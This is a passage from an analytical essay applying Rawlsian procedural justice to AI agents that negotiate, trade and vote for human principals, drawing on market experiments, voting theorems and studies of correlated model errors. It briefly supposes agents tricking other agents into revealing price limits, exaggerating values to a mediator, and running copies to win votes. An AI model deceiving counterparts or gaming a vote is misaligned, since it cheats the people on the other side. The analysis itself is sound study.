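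The rankings are better evidence. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 preferred their results with Opus while 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, but it is also compatible with about three quarters of people preferring Opus. The stronger model clearly got better results. There is no clear sign that people noticed, though this doesn't prove that they couldn't.

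### Models and instructions

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and the effect was not significant once Anthropic controlled for those prices. The instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with those of their agents. The rankings agreed on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would match 22 or 23. Anthropic re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions,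 and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

Instructions may matter more when people put more work into them. Participants in Project Deal had only made a few remarks in an interview, whereas entrants in a competition described by MIT Sloan designed prompts for their negotiating agents. The entrants came from more than 40 countries, and the agents took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmth helped, while aggression risked ending the talks without a deal.

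Fairness depends partly on whether an agent's model or its instructions affect the outcome more. If careful instructions could make up for a weak model, a principal could overcome the disadvantage with some effort. Otherwise the principal needs a better model, which usually costs more.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) examined what the better negotiators do differently. They ran 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading models, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every model. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum, so neither knew whether any price would suit both.

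The most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to close the deal. It had the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals, although such hard bargaining might be expected to lose sales. A model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. The stronger models performed about equally well on cheap and expensive items, whereas the weaker ones did well only when the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wide.

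Starting high works because it lets a seller charge different buyers different prices. Suppose a seller asks for 110 credits and lowers the price by 10 each round, and buyers accept the first price within their limit. A buyer with a limit of 95 pays 90, and one with a limit of 75 pays 70. A seller who opened at 70 would have sold to both for 20 credits less in total.

Other studies have found large differences between models. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which agents' negotiating skills varied widely, making delegation "an inherently imbalanced game". In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models ran simulated businesses, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81.1 per cent of the available bargaining range when it bought from suppliers, and Kimi K2.6 kept 59.6 per cent. If the laboratory's agent kept the same shares of the range from 60 to 90, it would pay the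 newspaper about 65.7 credits using Claude and 72.1 using Kimi. The benchmark's results varied about four times as much between models as between the suppliers' bargaining styles.

Weak agents can also accept deals that are unfair even if we treat negotiation as pure procedural justice. Bergemann and colleagues note that even leading models sometimes accept deals that leave their own side worse off than no deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, found that more capable models avoided such contracts more reliably. If the newspaper's agent sells the hours for 55 credits after the newspaper set a minimum of 60, the newspaper never consented to the price, so the deal is unfair to it even if the laboratory's agent did nothing wrong.

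### Information and speed

An agent that knows the other side's limit can gain at the other side's expense, even if both agents are equally skilled. Suppose 4 hours are worth 90 credits to the laboratory, and the newspaper's minimum price is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 90. The laboratory's agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it doesn't know the minimum, its best offer is 60, which the newspaper accepts half the time. If it knows the minimum, it can offer just above that price every time.

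| What the laboratory's agent knows | Worthwhile sales completed | Laboratory's average gain | Newspaper's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range of possible minimums | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| The exact minimum | 100% | Just under 30 | Just over 0 |

The extra knowledge makes the market fully efficient and takes away nearly all of the newspaper's gain. Whether it also breaks a background condition depends mainly on how the laboratory's agent got it. Estimating the figure from the laboratory's own past purchases is ordinary preparation, but if the agent tricked the newspaper's agent into revealing it, the negotiation wasn't honest.

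Agents also differ in how much they know about their own principals. In Project Swap, Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the participants, not because they traded badly. In Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. An agent that had read years of his messages might have avoided that mistake, so people who keep their messages private may get worse results than those who share them.

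Speed can matter too. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for what they chose. Every model they tested had a strong bias towards the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality. The bias came from the customers' agents, not the market's rules, so it may be weaker or absent in newer models, and an operator would have to test the current ones to find out.

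A restaurant that loses business because its computer server is slow has a stronger complaint than one whose agent described the menu badly, because getting a reply a second sooner doesn't help a customer who wants dinner at eight. The customer has a complaint too, because if their agent accepts the first proposal, it may miss a better meal.

An operator could hold all proposals for a minute and then present them in random order. But if the customer's agent still took the first one on the list, each of five restaurants would have a one in five chance of the order, however good its food. The operator would have replaced a race with a lottery among businesses with unequal claims. It would be better for the agent to score every proposal separately before comparing them.

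### Skill as a legitimate advantage

People already differ in how well they bargain. Bergemann and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which patient buyers paid less and experienced traders got more of the gains. Few people would call those sales unfair for that reason. People also hire lawyers and estate agents to negotiate for them, and a client who chose a good one hasn't cheated anybody. Nozick would presumably see a better AI agent as one more thing that people may buy with money they are entitled to.

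Skill can also increase the total gains, not just redistribute them. Opus completed more deals than Haiku, and the best negotiator in the Yale tournament had the highest rate of deals. An operator who banned strong agents to protect weak ones could therefore make both sides poorer.

The comparison with lawyers supports this position less than it seems to. A trial has a correct verdict, and if a guilty defendant goes free because his lawyer was better than the prosecutor, the court has made a mistake. Many countries provide lawyers for defendants who can't afford them because unequal representation makes such mistakes more likely. A lawyer negotiating a sale is a closer parallel, since a sale has no correct price, but that lawyer also has professional duties, including some towards people on the other side. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has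 consulted law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party.

People who face a skilled lawyer usually know it and can look for one of their own. But a principal represented by an AI agent may know nothing about the other side's model and little more about its own.

### An advantage that nobody notices

The opposing position is that an advantage undermines consent when one side has bought it and the other hasn't noticed it. A gambler who knows that the zero on a roulette wheel favors the house can't complain much about the odds. But a principal who wrongly believes her agent is as good as any other has agreed to something different from what she gets. She can't protect herself by turning down bad offers either, because her agent decides which offers to reject.

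Buyers may not notice the problem from experience. Suppose a buyer makes some purchases with each of two agents, the weaker one pays $2.45 more on average, and prices for comparable goods vary with a standard deviation of $10. The buyer would need about 134 purchases with each agent before the difference between the two averages reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. At the rate of the real market in Project Deal, that would take about 50 weeks of trading, even if every deal were a purchase.

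This weakens the usual reply that customers will abandon bad agents. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on their quality and firms to compete to supply them. Competition can close the gap only if customers can tell good agents from bad ones. Customers who refuse to use an agent may still be at a disadvantage, because leading models in *PieArena* (2026) matched MBA students at negotiating business-school cases.

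Someone who defends letting skill affect prices can answer that a buyer who values a lamp at $20 and pays $14.45 instead of $12 is still $5.55 better off, and that no buyer is entitled to the lowest price the seller would have taken. That is a good answer for one lamp, but a weaker one if the same people overpay on every purchase for years, since the other side can spend its gains on still better agents. Rawls's worry that separately fair transactions can erode a fair starting point applies here, even if everyone starts with equal currency.

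A reasonable test is whether the disadvantaged principal could have discovered the gap and closed it for much less than the gap cost them. An eBay seller can read about bargaining and practise. The participants with Haiku in Project Deal could neither discover the gap nor close it, because they didn't know the models differed and couldn't choose between them. If those trades had been real, the fact that everyone followed the same rules would not have been enough to justify the prices.

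### Remedies

Suppose the newspaper sells its hours to the laboratory every night, and its agent, the weaker of the two, gets 66 credits instead of 75. Each remedy below would change either the price or the reason for accepting it.

| Remedy | Price | Type of procedural justice |
|---|---|---|
| Tell both principals how good the agents are | 66, unless the newspaper changes its agent | Quasi-pure, with better-informed consent |
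| Give both sides the same model | About 75 if the agents are then evenly matched | Quasi-pure, with a more equal start |
| Let a mediator split the gains equally | 75 if it knows the true values | Perfect if it can verify the values, otherwise imperfect |
| Allow only prices from 70 to 80 | At least 70 | Quasi-pure, with a narrower range |

Disclosure interferes least with the principals' choices. It would have to include some measure of performance, since few people can tell from a model's name how well it bargains. Just showing people their results might not help, because Project Deal's participants saw four sets of results side by side and still didn't clearly prefer those from Opus.

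Telling principals about the gap can also start an arms race. Suppose the better model costs 1,000 credits a year, and having it on only one side moves the price by 9 credits on each of 300 nights. A principal who buys it alone gains 1,700 credits after paying for it, while the other loses 2,700. If both buy it, the price returns to 75 and each is 1,000 credits poorer. Yet buying is better for each side whatever the other does, so both will probably buy it unless they can agree not to. The money isn't entirely wasted if better agents also find deals that cheaper ones miss.

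An agreement to use the same cheap model would save both sides money, but one agent may still negotiate better because it has better information or further training. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained to negotiate reached a deal with a stubborn seller 40 per cent of the time, compared with 6.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, even with its reasoning set to high. A rule about models would therefore have to cover their training, or require both principals to use agents from the same provider on the same terms.

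Even identical agents don't always split the gains evenly. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over a sale, exchanging up to six messages. An equal split of the gains scored 1, more uneven splits scored lower, and failure to agree scored 0. If both sides would gain from any price between 60 and 90, a price of 75 would score 1 and a price of 85 would score 0.56. In one condition, the agents learned only whether a worthwhile price existed. In another, they learned both sides' values.

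| Model on both sides | Average score when told whether a worthwhile price exists | Average score when told both values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Giving all agents the same information isn't a dependable remedy. In one experiment, two agents exchanged two kinds of goods. When they learned each other's exact values rather than just which kind the other preferred, Claude Sonnet 5's total gains rose from 72 to 86 per cent of the maximum, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 98 to 91 per cent. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, revealing all the values cut Claude Opus 5.5's total gains from 95 to 64 per cent of the maximum. A seller who knows that a buyer would pay 90 credits may ask for 85, while the buyer, knowing that the seller's cost is 60, offers 65. They then miss a sale that would have gained them 30 credits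 in total.

Erdogan and colleagues suggest that a mediator could receive the exact values and construct an agreement without showing them to the other side. AI could fill this role, and MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* lists mediation among AI's possible uses in negotiation. The principals would first have to agree on a standard, such as an equal split of the gains. That standard would determine a right price, so the market would no longer be quasi-pure.

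A mediator that can't check the values is easy to exploit. If the newspaper's agent says its hours are worth 70 instead of 60 and the laboratory's agent truthfully reports 90, the price rises from 75 to 80. If the newspaper's agent reports 78 and the laboratory's reports 72, the mediator finds no price acceptable to both, and both lose the benefit of a sale. More capable agents will be better at judging how far to exaggerate, so they will still have an advantage. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to such a mediator too, so without a subsidy it would miss some worthwhile sales.

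The mediator could instead set a fixed price of 75 that either side may refuse, so bargaining skill would make no difference. But on a night when the hours are worth 80 to the newspaper and 90 to the laboratory, the newspaper would refuse, and they would miss a sale that could have benefited both.

Limits on outcomes work even when nobody can measure the agents' ability. If the price must be between 70 and 80 credits, no agent can move it more than 5 credits from the middle, however skilled it is. But the operator has to choose the limits without knowing what the sale is worth to each side, and on a night when the newspaper needs at least 82 credits, the ceiling prevents the sale. Wider limits prevent fewer sales but give less protection. The operator could avoid that trade-off by leaving individual prices alone and correcting the yearly totals, for instance by requiring a side that captured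 more than 60 per cent of the year's gains to return the excess. That would require reliable records of what each sale was worth to both sides, and the principals have an incentive to misreport those values.

For a single cheap purchase, disclosure is probably enough. When the same principals trade every night, small losses add up, so the case for giving both the same agent or limiting the results is stronger. If the operator can afford only one strong agent, the laboratory and newspaper could take turns using it. Anthropic's random assignment gave every participant an equal chance of the better model in each mixed market, but some people got Haiku both times, whereas taking turns would have given everyone Opus once.

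## Which type fits a vote among agents?

Either side can refuse a negotiated deal, but a vote binds the people who lose it. Agents may vote to settle what a group wants or to answer a factual question. Suppose the laboratory, the newspaper and the manufacturer jointly own a machine, and their agents vote on whether to buy more memory or faster processors. This vote settles what the group wants, so it looks more like pure procedural justice, unless the group has a will of its own that exists before anyone votes. Now suppose the machine crashed last night, and the agents vote on whether the manufacturer's job caused it. That question has a true answer whatever anyone wants, so the vote resembles a trial and is a case of imperfect procedural justice.

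### Majority rule from fairness alone

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May published an argument for majority rule that doesn't depend on whether majorities decide well. It is one of the three formal arguments for majority rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. May considered a choice between two options in which each voter supports one of them or abstains, and he set three conditions:

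- Anonymity: the result depends on the votes, not on who cast them.
- Neutrality: the rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or ahead and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

Simple majority voting is the only rule that meets all three. Suppose the laboratory votes for memory, the newspaper votes for processors and the manufacturer abstains. If the laboratory and the newspaper swapped votes, the result would have to stay the same under anonymity but reverse under neutrality, so it must be a tie. If the manufacturer then votes for memory, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in memory's favour. The same steps work for any number of voters.

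A rule that gives the laboratory two votes violates anonymity, and a rule that requires a two-thirds majority to buy processors violates neutrality. Tossing a coin instead of counting the votes treats all voters and both options alike but violates positive responsiveness.

With two options, the vote can also be read as a case of perfect procedural justice. The standard, "the option that more principals prefer", is independent of voting. No agent can gain by voting for the option its principal likes less, so a majority vote is sure to meet the standard if every agent votes and knows its principal's preference. On this reading, it would be just as fair for the operator to count the preferences in the principals' files instead. Someone who thinks the result is fair because the principals decided it themselves would object, just as the newspaper could object to a scheduler that imposed predicted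 deals.

### Is there a will of the group?

That standard can disappear when there are three options. Suppose the group could also buy storage, and the principals rank the upgrades as follows:

| Principal | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Memory | Processors | Storage |
| Newspaper | Processors | Storage | Memory |
| Manufacturer | Storage | Memory | Processors |

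Memory beats processors, processors beat storage, and storage beats memory, each by two votes to one. Whatever the group buys, two of its three members would have preferred something else. If the agents vote on one pair and then vote between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the upgrade.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings avoids this kind of problem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. And no single voter's preferences may always prevail.

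A group can sometimes have a will despite Arrow's theorem. Suppose the options are 2, 4 or 8 hours of maintenance a week, and each principal likes an option less the further it is from that principal's favourite. Then the middle principal's favourite beats every other option in a direct vote. The theorem also applies only to rules based on rankings. A rule that used the strength of preferences could avoid it, but someone would have to compare how much an upgrade matters to a newspaper with how much it matters to a laboratory.

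Even without a cycle, reasonable rules can disagree. Suppose nine agents vote on the upgrades.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Memory | Processors | Storage |
| 3 | Storage | Processors | Memory |
| 2 | Processors | Storage | Memory |

Memory gets the most first-choice votes. In a run-off between the two leading options, storage beats memory by five votes to four. But processors beat both in head-to-head votes, memory by five to four and storage by six to three. So an observer who knew every preference could not name the group's choice without first choosing a voting rule.

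The votes may not reveal those preferences anyway. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and the rule doesn't use chance, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter always gets their favourite. For example, if the nine agents count only first choices, the two that prefer processors do better to vote for storage, which then wins with five votes. If they vote for processors, memory wins, which is their last choice.

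Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, describes how an anti-democratic reading of these results emerged in the 1980s and how democratic theorists answered it. Some argued that cycles are good for democracy, presumably because today's losers can hope to win tomorrow. Others thought that discussion would make cycles rarer, or that votes approximate an independent standard of justice. Only the last view implies that a vote has a right answer. Without one, a vote among three or more upgrades is a case of quasi-pure procedural justice. The group can exclude any upgrade that every member thinks worse than the same alternative, but whether the choice among the rest is fair depends on the rule. The members should therefore agree on the rule, including the order of any votes, before they know whom it will favour.

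### Estlund's coin

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), the philosopher David Estlund argued that fairness alone can't explain why groups should vote. When people disagree about two options, they can toss a coin, and "nothing could be fairer". Yet citizens would have little moral reason to obey a law that their government chose by tossing a coin. Estlund concluded that the fairness of a democratic procedure does little to make its decisions legitimate.

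Adding discussion doesn't answer the objection. Estlund imagined a "post-deliberative coin flip", in which citizens debate and then choose at random among all the options that still have at least one supporter. This treats unpopular views even more equally than a vote does. People who still prefer a vote must think that discussion and voting tend to find options that are better by a standard independent of the procedure.

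One reply is that a vote, unlike a coin toss, tends to select what most people think best. This is a good reason to vote on the upgrade. If two of the three principals want memory, a majority vote satisfies two of them, while a coin toss satisfies one and a half on average. But anyone who gives this reason is judging the procedure by its results, which weakens the claim that the vote is pure procedural justice. May's third condition also weakens that claim, because it requires the result to follow what the voters want.

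Thomas Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, gives a reason that doesn't depend on results. On his account, democracy has intrinsic value because it publicly treats people as equals by giving each an equal say, whereas a coin gives nobody a say. A possible answer is a procedure from Estlund's essay called "Queen for a Day", in which one randomly drawn voter decides. Everyone has an equal chance of being decisive, and someone always is, whereas in a large election usually nobody is. Estlund knew of no strong moral argument for preferring ordinary voting, except that it might make better decisions.

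Estlund's view is that a decision is legitimate if the procedure is fair and people can reasonably regard it as the best available at finding good answers, provided it does better than chance. The losers don't have to believe that the majority was right. This is close to Rawls's treatment of constitutions as imperfect procedural justice. The weak point is the evidence that votes find good answers. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) accepted a critic's point that he had offered little defence of the claim that democracies tend to decide well.

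Estlund's objection is less troubling for the machine than for a state. The principals joined the group voluntarily, and if they like both upgrades about equally, a coin toss would be a sensible way to choose. Christiano's argument also applies more naturally to citizens than to firms that share a computer. A better reason for the principals to vote is that they are spending their own money and want to get what most of them prefer.

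### Who gets a vote when agents can be copied?

May's conditions don't specify who can vote. If every agent has a vote, the newspaper can run three copies of its agent and win every decision by three to two. Extra entries in a lottery only improve a principal's chances, but extra votes can guarantee it a majority. Anonymity makes this harder to prevent, because the counting rule can't consider who cast each vote.

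The obvious remedy is to give votes to principals instead of agents. Three copies serving the newspaper would share one vote, and one agent serving two principals would cast two. But someone would then have to establish who the principals are, and a company might register two subsidiaries to get extra votes.

Another remedy is to give each principal votes in proportion to what it has paid towards the machine. Copying then achieves nothing, because a principal that divides 9 credits among nine agents still has 9 credits' worth of votes. But one rich principal may win every time. Some proposals reduce this advantage by setting votes equal to the square root of the credits spent, so that 9 credits buy only 3 votes. However, nine copies that spend 1 credit each would then get 9 votes between them, so this rule needs reliable identity checks even more than ordinary voting does.

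### Equal voice

Caiata and colleagues study groups that choose repeatedly among options, each of which can reward agents differently. A group's policy sets the probability of choosing each option, and they propose that each agent should control an equal share of the total probability. In their example, two agents get a reward of 1 from option 1 and nothing from option 2, while a third gets the reverse.

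| Aim | Chance of option 1 | Chance of option 2 | Agents 1 and 2 each expect | Agent 3 expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Equal outcomes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Maximum welfare | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A majority vote would choose option 1 every time, which maximises welfare, but agent 3 would never get its way. Equal voice gives agent 3 one choice in three. Queen for a Day produces this policy on average, and under that rule no agent can gain by naming an option other than its favourite. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to the rule because it uses chance.

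Caiata and colleagues compared policies in 7,776 synthetic cases with two to ten agents and two to ten options. The highest possible score for each aim is 1.

| What the policy aims at | Equal voice score | Equality score | Total reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equal outcomes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Maximum welfare | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The best result for the worst-off agent | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

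Equal voice reduces the other two scores only slightly here, although the equality score is lenient because it uses squared differences between rewards, which are small when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the three-agent example, the equal-voice policy would score 0.93 for equality even though agent 3's expected reward is half that of the others. In a test based on the rankings of 50 real people, the equal-voice policy achieved 90 per cent of the maximum total reward, while the policy that maximised welfare scored only 0.38 for equal voice.

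The aims can conflict despite the good averages. Caiata and colleagues prove that in some cases no policy can satisfy both equal voice and equal outcomes, or both equal voice and maximum welfare. Suppose agent 1 gets half a unit of reward from option 1, two other agents each get a full unit from option 2, and there are no other rewards. Equal voice requires choosing option 1 with probability 1/3 and option 2 with probability 2/3. Equal outcomes requires the reverse, and maximum welfare requires always choosing option 2.

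In another of their examples, equal voice reduces the total reward by about a quarter. Agent 1 gets 1 from option 1 and 0.99 from option 2, while agent 2 gets 0 from option 1 and 1 from option 2. Equal voice gives each option a half chance, so agent 1 expects 0.995 and agent 2 expects 0.5, for a total of 1.495. Always choosing option 2 would produce a total of 1.99. Compared with that, equal voice gives agent 1 0.005 more and agent 2 0.5 less.

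Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value representation for its own sake, and they treat each agent's share as non-transferable. But agent 1 would presumably give up its share for a payment of 0.01, which would leave both agents better off. The resulting policy would score only 0.5 for equal voice, even though both agents freely agreed to it. Someone who believes in pure procedural justice should find that score hard to accept.

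Rawls's pure type inspired the proposal, but the score is a standard for judging policies. Anyone who knows the agents' favourites can calculate it without knowing how the group reached the policy. If the rewards are known, computing an equal-voice policy is perfect procedural justice. Caiata and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns the favourites from the rewards agents receive, but it finds them only with high probability, so using it is imperfect procedural justice. In that version no agent casts a vote or makes an argument, so the woman whom the traffic judge ignored might not recognise it as having a voice. The pure type fits only the individual draw, where either option is a fair result if the chances were right.

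The score also takes the number of agents as given, so if the newspaper runs three copies among five agents, its favourite option gets a 3/5 chance and the policy still scores 1. If one of ten agents most wants to delete everyone else's files, equal voice gives that option a one in ten chance. Estlund noted the same risk in Queen for a Day, where sometimes a few evil voters get to decide and sometimes a few unusually wise ones do. A group that uses equal voice should first exclude options that violate anyone's rights, which makes the procedure quasi-pure.

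### Votes that seek a correct answer

The case for having the agents vote on what caused the crash rests on accuracy. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote can be far more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose each voter is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. Three voters are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. With eleven voters, this rises to 92 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right just 25 per cent of the time.

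Those figures are averages over all possible votes, and a narrow result is much weaker evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that a majority of 14 such voters is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent when the vote is 8–6. By the same formula, a 6–5 majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single voter.

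*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem: two options, equally competent voters who do better than chance, and votes that don't influence each other or share an outside influence. Language models often don't meet the last assumption. Suppose 60 per cent of questions are easy and the rest contain a trap, and each voter gets 90 per cent of the easy questions right but only 40 per cent of the others. Each voter is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the gain from voting disappears.

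| Number of voters | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if voters fall for the same traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 60% |

A very large group gets all the easy questions right and all the trap questions wrong. The correlation between two voters' errors in this example is about 0.29. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number of independent voters as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation, so eleven voters here count as about 2.9. Even that is too optimistic as a guide to accuracy, since three independent voters would be right 78 per cent of the time, which is more often than these eleven are.

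### How often language models share errors

Researchers have measured correlations about this large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

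Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

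A majority vote may therefore do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority often didn't. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) is one exception. It used one model in three different ways to classify speakers at council meetings, and the vote did slightly better than any of the three.

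| Study | Voters | Majority vote | Best single voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main test | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* | 3 | 87.7% | 86.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because a group may not know in advance which voter is best. The best judge in Kohli's main test was Qwen3-32B, but on the second set of sentences it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A vote protects the group against choosing a bad model, even if it rarely beats the best one.

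Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used classifiers to infer 15 models' verdicts on factual claims from their internal activations. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But two models from different families both accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for two models from the same family. With another kind of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

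Selecting models for how differently they behave seems to work better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard exam. On that exam, the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered, so part of their advantage came from disagreeing instead of settling on a wrong answer.

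A vote can't produce the right answer when every voter is wrong, however the votes are counted. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a pool failed the same 5.2 per cent of problems on a mathematics benchmark, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8 per cent. Correlations between pairs of models don't determine this limit. If three models are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

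### Voting and debate

Copies of one model share its misconceptions, and *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes them as a maximally correlated group. Voting can still remove their random errors. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, either voting immediately or debating for several rounds before voting.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
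|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting among copies of Qwen raised accuracy in arithmetic from 81 to 99 per cent, because a copy that makes a mistake usually gives a different wrong answer from the others. On a test of predicting which reply people would prefer, voting raised accuracy only from 48 to 49 per cent.

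Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate with a model in which agents shift their beliefs towards the answers they see, so debate spreads opinions without adding evidence. Suppose every agent puts 70 per cent of its belief in the right answer and gives that answer 70 per cent of the time. Seeing right answers strengthens an agent's belief in the right answer, and seeing wrong ones weakens it. On average 70 per cent of the answers it sees are right, so its expected belief stays at 70 per cent.

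That need not be true if agents can recognise a good argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a rival theory in which debate beats voting under certain conditions. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate consistently beat voting with Qwen3-4B but made little difference with the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B. More capable agents may therefore benefit more from debate, but it can fail with better models too. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), three debating copies of GPT-5-mini scored at most 80.6 per cent on questions about legal contracts, while a single copy scored 83.4 per cent.

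A debate can also end with the wrong side in the majority. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents from different companies debated for two rounds and then voted. The majority was right in 74.3 per cent of cases, and in another 10 per cent only a minority had the right answer. An agent that loses such a vote has no strong reason to change its mind, especially if the agents that outvoted it run on the same model.

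### Votes that mix both questions

Suppose the agents vote on whether the manufacturer should pay 40 credits for last night's crash. The laboratory's agent votes yes because it believes the manufacturer's job caused the crash, while the newspaper's agent votes yes because its principal would receive half the money. The jury theorem doesn't apply to this vote, because the newspaper's agent isn't voting on what caused the crash. It would be better to agree on the payment for a crash in advance and vote only on the cause.

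The two kinds of vote also call for different treatment of the voters. In a vote on what caused the crash, the group may leave out interested parties, count identical agents once or rely on the agent with the best record, since the aim is to find the truth. In a vote on which upgrade to buy, leaving out the manufacturer because its agent runs on a weaker model would deny the manufacturer a say over its own money.

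An honest, unanimous vote doesn't make the payment correct if the agents wrongly blame the manufacturer. On Estlund's view, the manufacturer may still have to pay for the time being, if the vote was fair and the best available way to find the cause. But it needn't accept the verdict as true, and it should get its 40 credits back if the logs later show that a faulty power supply was responsible.

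## What should be measured for each type?

The group can check its vote on the crash against the machine's logs, but it has nothing similar for its vote on the upgrade. An evaluator's first step is therefore to write down the independent standard for the outcome, or to state that there is none, preferably before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a laboratory that has just lost a draw may decide that urgency should have counted.

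The wording should be precise enough that two people who apply it separately get the same answer. "Hours in proportion to the computing each job turns out to use" is precise enough, but "a reasonable share of the hours" isn't.

| Type | Standard to write down | What to measure | What shows a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | None | Rule-following, background conditions and the effect of swapping roles | A broken rule, a missing condition, or prospects that depend on an arbitrary role |
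| Perfect | The right outcomes | The proof and its assumptions | A single wrong outcome |
| Imperfect | The right outcomes | How often the procedure errs, in which direction, at whose expense, and whether anyone corrects the errors | More errors, or more lopsided ones, than a feasible alternative would make |
| Quasi-pure | The outcomes to exclude | The limits first, then the same things as for a pure procedure | An outcome outside the limits or a fault in the procedure |

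### Pure procedures

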